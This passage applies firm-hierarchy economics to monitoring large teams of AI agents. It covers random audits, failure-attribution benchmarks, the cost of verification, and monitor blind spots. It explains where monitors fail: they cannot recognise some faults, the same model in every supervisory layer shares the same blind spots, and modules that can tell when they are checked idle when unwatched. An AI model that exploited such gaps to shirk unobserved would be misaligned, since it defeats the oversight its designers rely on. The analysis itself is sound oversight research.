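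But each layer may also lose some control. If every layer carries out 95 per cent of what the layer above intends, the bottom of six layers carries out $0.95^6$, or about 74 per cent, of what the top intends. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson used this loss to explain why firms don't grow without limit. A boss can supervise only so many subordinates, so a growing firm has to add layers, and each layer distorts the instructions going down and the reports coming up.

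For example, suppose a worker who did exactly what the owner wanted would produce 1.5 times his pay, and supervisors earn the same as workers. With five layers, the firm has 100,000 workers and 11,111 supervisors, and it keeps 77 per cent control. Its output is worth about 116,000 times one worker's pay and its wage bill is 111,111 times, so it makes a small profit. A sixth layer would multiply the workforce by ten, but control would fall to 74 per cent and the firm would make a loss. The best size depends heavily on how much control each layer keeps:

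| Control kept at each layer | Most profitable number of layers | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 2 | 100 |
| 95 per cent | 5 | 100,000 |
| 99 per cent | 29 | $10^{29}$ |

At 99 per cent, control loss no longer limits the size of any real firm.

Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978) that the limit depends on how supervisors check. If workers know when their supervisor is watching, they work only then. The subordinates of a supervisor who works 95 per cent of the time therefore work at most 95 per cent of the time, and the losses multiply from layer to layer, as in Williamson's account.

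Unannounced checks can prevent this. Suppose a worker gains 1 by idling for a day and loses 30 if he is caught, and his supervisor checks one of ten workers at random each day. A worker who idles then loses 3 on average, which is more than he gains, so he works. If the supervisor skips 5 per cent of his checks, the average loss is still 2.85, which is enough to keep the worker working. The supervisor's own boss can check him in the same way, so the firm can add layers without losing control.

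Random checks could work on modules in training too, as long as nothing in a module's input reveals which runs the designer will check. But a worker can read about the penalty in his contract, while a module learns about it only from runs in which a check catches it. If the designer checks a fraction $q$ of runs and wants idling to cost $c$ on average, the penalty has to be $c/q$, and its variance is

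$$\frac{c^2(1-q)}{q}.$$

With $c = 3$, the variance is 81 if she checks one run in ten and 891 if she checks one in a hundred. Rare checks with heavy penalties require less monitoring but make the training signal noisier, and in large teams that signal is already too noisy.

The problem Williamson described with reports is easier to avoid in software, because the top supervisor can read any module's log directly. It still arises if each supervisor reads only a summary from the layer below. In Cursor's tree of planners, for instance, workers reported to the planner above them.

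### Checking every module, every pair or a sample

Checking each of a million modules once takes a million checks. But some faults appear only when two modules work together, as happened with some pairs of files in Carlini's compiler project. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs among $n$ modules, or about 500 billion for a million modules. A supervisor who watches ten modules can compare the 45 pairs among them, so the 100,000 supervisors in the lowest layer cover 4.5 million pairs, less than 0.001 per cent of the total.

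A random sample is far smaller. If a fraction $p$ of runs contain a fault, the chance that $k$ randomly chosen runs are all sound is $(1-p)^k$. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault, the designer needs $(1-p)^k \le 0.05$, or

$$k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The number of modules doesn't appear in the formula. If the auditor recognizes only a fraction $d$ of the faults it sees, $pd$ replaces $p$:

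| Share of runs with a fault | Audits if the auditor recognizes every fault | Audits if it recognizes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Auditing 299 runs gives a 95 per cent chance of detecting a fault that affects 1 per cent of runs, whether the team has a thousand modules or a million, but it does not show which modules are responsible. To test each of a million modules separately for a 1 per cent failure rate, the designer would need 299 audits per module, or 299 million in total. Sampling is also poor at finding a few bad modules among many good ones. If ten modules in a million always fail and the rest never do, the designer has to audit about 259,000 different modules for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten.

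Clashing pairs can be just as hard to find. If each module in a team of a million clashes with exactly one other, there are 500,000 clashing pairs, but they make up only about one in a million of all pairs. Sampling pairs at random takes about 3 million checks to have a 95% chance of finding one clash.

False alarms add to the work of monitoring when faults are rare. Suppose an auditor examines a million runs, 1,000 of them faulty, and catches 90 per cent of the faults but also flags 1 per cent of the sound runs. It reports 900 real faults and 9,990 false ones, so somebody has to check about twelve reports to find each real fault.

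### Finding the agent and the step

The designer often knows that a run failed, because the program doesn't pass its tests or the answer is wrong. She then has to find which agent caused the failure, and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) called this failure attribution in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and built the Who&When benchmark to test it.

The benchmark contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, each for a single question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The longer logs, with up to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. The task is to find the earliest decisive mistake, meaning the first one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This criterion is close to a difference reward, except that it replaces the agent's action with a correct one rather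 than a default one.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs, about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. If a system ran a million tasks a day and 1 per cent failed, experts working at that speed would need about 4,600 hours to label one day's failures.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to do the experts' job in several ways. It could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly decide which half of the log contained the mistake. A combined method read the whole log to choose an agent and then went through that agent's steps. On the Magentic-One logs, the results were:

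| Method | Tokens per log | Right agent, per cent | Right step, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17,106 | 57.0 | 4.4 |
| Repeated halving | 34,659 | 44.0 | 6.9 |
| One step at a time | 87,720 | 36.0 | 7.9 |
| Combined | 149,177 | 57.0 | 12.3 |

The combined method used almost nine times as many tokens as a single reading and still named the wrong step in seven cases out of eight. Averaged across short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the task, the best of the three basic methods at finding the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time. A different method was best at finding the step, and it was right 14.2 per cent of the time. On the short logs, reading everything at once was worse at finding the step than guessing at random, which is right 19 per cent of the time.

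Accuracy fell as the logs got longer. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three basic methods found almost none of the decisive steps. However, each method correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that caused the most failures overall, and a designer deciding which agent to improve may need to know only that.

### Better models and fuller logs

Attribution has improved considerably since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMFA, which works backwards from the wrong answer. It finds which earlier steps supplied the information behind that answer, traces how an error passed from one step to the next, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates. A language model then judges whether repairing each one would have made the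 run succeed, without rerunning it.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked newer models to find the mistake. The table gives the percentage of logs in which each model identified the right agent, followed by the percentage in which it identified the right step.

| Method and model | Short logs | Magentic-One logs |
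|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once, GPT-4o, without the correct answer | 51.1 / 13.5 | 53.4 / 3.5 |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | 66.7 / 50.0 | 74.1 / 32.8 |
| Direct question, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 / 52.4 | 67.9 / 35.7 |
| Direct question, Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 / 46.0 | 78.6 / 39.3 |
| Direct question, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 / 50.8 | 82.1 / 35.7 |

The comparison is rough because the methods weren't all tested on the same logs. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 Magentic-One logs, in which each log accounts for 3.6 percentage points. EMFA beat the previous best method on such logs by 3.45 points, or two logs out of 58. Still, the improvement since 2025 is much too large to be due to chance, and recent models do about as well with a plain question as GPT-4o does with an elaborate procedure.

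On the longer logs, with the same kind of prompt, the large commercial models found 25.0 to 39.3 per cent of the steps, while the small open models found at most 10.7 per cent. Zheng and colleagues describe the commercial models as only modestly better, but these figures suggest a larger difference.

They also got better results from small models by training a simple classifier to pick out the decisive step from a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it reads the log. With a 7B model, the classifier found the step in 47.6 per cent of the short logs, while the best prompt found it in 14.3 per cent. On the longer logs, the figures were 28.6 and 7.1 per cent. Reading a log once with a small model takes little compute, but somebody has to label failures to train the classifier. The classifier may also have learned partly where in a log such mistakes tend to occur, which might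 not carry over to another team.

Some errors in attribution come from missing information. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that these gaps make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 per cent of cases. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with every agent's full input and a working copy of the system. An agent based on GPT-4o that could look up individual steps named the right step in 17 per cent of runs when it saw only outputs and in 30 per cent when it saw everything. Its accuracy in naming the agent at fault rose from 54 to 66 per cent.

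Rerunning the system helped less. After the agent chose up to three suspects, the system replayed the run with each suspected mistake corrected and watched the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent when the agent knew the right answer to the task, and from 26.1 to 27.6 per cent when it didn't.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also found that, in Magentic-One's runs, attribution identified 52 per cent of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8 per cent of those in the first third. A bad plan may look sensible until a later agent fails to carry it out. Averaging over more logs would reduce random errors but not this bias. If a designer rewarded agents according to these attributions, planners would escape much of the blame they deserved.

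Experts don't always agree either. Before discussing their labels, TraceElephant's three annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent was to blame and 0.64 on which step, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Assigning blame is hard partly because it depends on a convention. If a researcher agent invents a fact and a verifier agent approves it, correcting either mistake could save the run. Who&When blames the researcher, whose mistake came first. TraceElephant blames the verifier if its job was to check facts, because the run could still have been saved until the verifier approved the invented fact.

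### Failures that belong to nobody

Attributing a failure to an agent assumes that the agent is at fault, but the cause may be how the designer set up the team. Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and sorted their failures into 14 types. In a later version, they developed these types from 150 logs, with high agreement between annotators (0.88), and applied them to more than 1,600 logs.

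The 14 types fall into three groups. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), 41.8 per cent of the failures in the original study were specification problems, such as ambiguous prompts and badly defined roles. Another 36.9 per cent were breakdowns between agents, and 21.3 per cent were failures to check the work properly.

Better checking would address the last group and might catch some of the others before they did harm. But an auditor that must name an agent at fault will blame one even when two agents received contradictory instructions, and retraining or replacing that agent wouldn't help. These shares describe systems from 2025 and could be different now, since newer models may cope better with vague instructions.

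Who&When, EMFA and TraceElephant also assume that exactly one agent acts at a time. When hundreds work in parallel, there is no single order of steps, and the earliest mistake may not be well defined. Zhang's survey of agent teams proposes recording a run as a graph of events that shows which agent created, instructed or reported to which other. This keeps the connections that a flat log loses, but it doesn't make the record shorter. According to Moonshot's figures, cited in the survey, Kimi K2.6 runs up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps, about thirty times as many steps as the longest log in Who&When. If such a run had as many tokens per step as the Magentic-One logs, reading it once would take more than a million tokens.

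### What checking adds to the bill

Checking work before it fails can take few resources. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of making coding agents check their work, using seven models and two sets of programming tasks. When nothing prompted them to check, the agents ran a recognizable test after only 6 to 14 per cent of the turns in which they edited code.

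The table shows each gain in percentage points of tasks solved, averaged over the seven models, and each cost as a multiple of the same agents' cost without the extra checking. The separate reviewer started with a fresh context and could run its own tests but couldn't change the program. Its cost includes the coder's revisions in response.

| Kind of checking | Terminal-Bench: gain | Cost | SWE-bench Verified: gain | Cost |
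|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions to check | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Rejecting the agent's claim to have finished | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Separate reviewer | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

A separate reviewer therefore improved results about as much as, or more than, having the coder recheck its own work, and it cost much less. The cost multiples are in money, so they depend on the price of the reviewer's model, Qwen3.7-Plus, relative to the coder's. Adding review rounds or reviewers raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench by at most another 3.5 points.

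Other arrangements require far more computation. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) measured agents whose actions had to pass a verifier, which could block an action and require a revision. Adding a planner and a verifier multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8 and the number of model calls by 1.6 to 2.2. Tokens rose faster than calls because each blocked attempt lengthened the conversation, which the model had to process again on every later call.

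The difference between 1.2 and 2.0 becomes decisive once the checkers need checking too. If checking costs a fraction $r$ of the work under review, and checking the checkers costs the same fraction of their work, the total is

$$r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

for any $r$ below 1. With $r = 0.1$, this gives the 11 per cent from the supervisors who each watched ten modules. With $r = 0.25$, it is 33 per cent. But if checking costs as much as the work itself, every layer costs as much as the last, and six layers of monitoring cost six times the work. The designer can avoid this by checking only a sample of the checks.

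Much of the work of review is reading. *Tokenomics* (2026) found that ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, used most of its tokens in code review, mainly because the agents kept sending the full program back and forth. When every module has its own reviewer, the total amount of reading grows in proportion to the number of modules if each reviewer reads only that module's work, but with the square of that number if each reads the whole team's log. In the second case, a team of a thousand needs 10,000 times as much reading as a team of ten.

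Messy code also takes more tokens to review. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) ran a five-agent review team on 465 sets of agent-written changes. The team used 3.5 to 6.1 per cent fewer tokens for each additional point the code scored on a maintainability scale, which would compound to 16 to 27 per cent fewer over five points. The study is observational, so other differences between the projects may explain part of this. If the effect is real, a coder that saves tokens by writing messy code makes its reviewers use more, and penalising the coder for its own token use would encourage this.

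A monitor can use fewer tokens by reading selectively. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes an auditor that looks only at the points where agents working on the same problem disagree. It used 973 tokens per problem, compared with 1,762 for a judge that read everything. But such an auditor has nothing to examine when all the agents make the same mistake.

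### How software differs from a firm

A designer can record every input and output of a language-model agent, and can sometimes rerun the agent to see what would have happened if it had acted differently. An employer can't rerun a worker's decisions this way, or record everything he reads and thinks. TraceElephant recorded its agents with a small program that sat between them and their models, so the agents didn't have to be changed.

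Copying helps even more, because copies of one model with the same instructions share the same tendencies, whereas auditing one human worker reveals little about the next. Spreading 299 audits across a million copies can reveal a fault that affects 1 per cent of their runs, and a single correction to the instructions may fix it in all of them. This advantage is smaller when the copies have different tasks or have read different things. A designer can also copy her monitors as the team grows, instead of recruiting or training more.

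A complete log is useful only to a reader who can interpret it, and the best models still miss the decisive step in about half of the short logs and more than 60 per cent of the long ones. Giving reviewers more to read doesn't always help either. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' experiments, reviewers who saw the coder's whole history did better on Terminal-Bench than those who saw only its changes to the program, but worse on a set of visual tasks such as games and charts.

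Copies of a monitor share its blind spots. In the earlier example, each reviewer misses 20 per cent of faults. Suppose no copy can recognize half of those faults, and each copy misses the rest independently by chance. Two copies then miss 11.1 per cent of all faults. Three miss 10.1 per cent, rather than the 0.8 per cent expected if all misses were independent, and a thousand still miss 10 per cent. After the second copy, the money is better spent on a monitor that misses different faults.

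Auditing more runs won't find a fault that the monitor can't recognize, because such a fault has $d = 0$ in the formula for random audits. Layered supervision won't find it either if the same model fills every layer, because the top supervisor will approve what the bottom one approved.

A monitor from a different model family won't necessarily do better. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used the same Qwen reviewer for all seven coders, two of which were also Qwen models. If shared blind spots were the main influence, those two should have gained less from the review. They gained less on SWE-bench Verified (an average of 2.6 points, against 6.5 for the other five) but more on Terminal-Bench (12.6 against 5.7). Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the Qwen coders also benefited more than most from simple reminders on Terminal-Bench, so they may have had more careless mistakes to correct.

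The monitor's contribution is also hard to measure. If one run in a thousand is faulty, a monitor that approves everything without reading it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Rewarding it for the number of faults it reports would encourage false alarms. The designer can instead plant known faults and count how many the monitor finds. If it finds 80 out of 100, its estimated detection rate is 80 per cent, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. That estimate applies to real faults only if they resemble the planted ones, and the designer can't plant a kind of fault she hasn't thought of.
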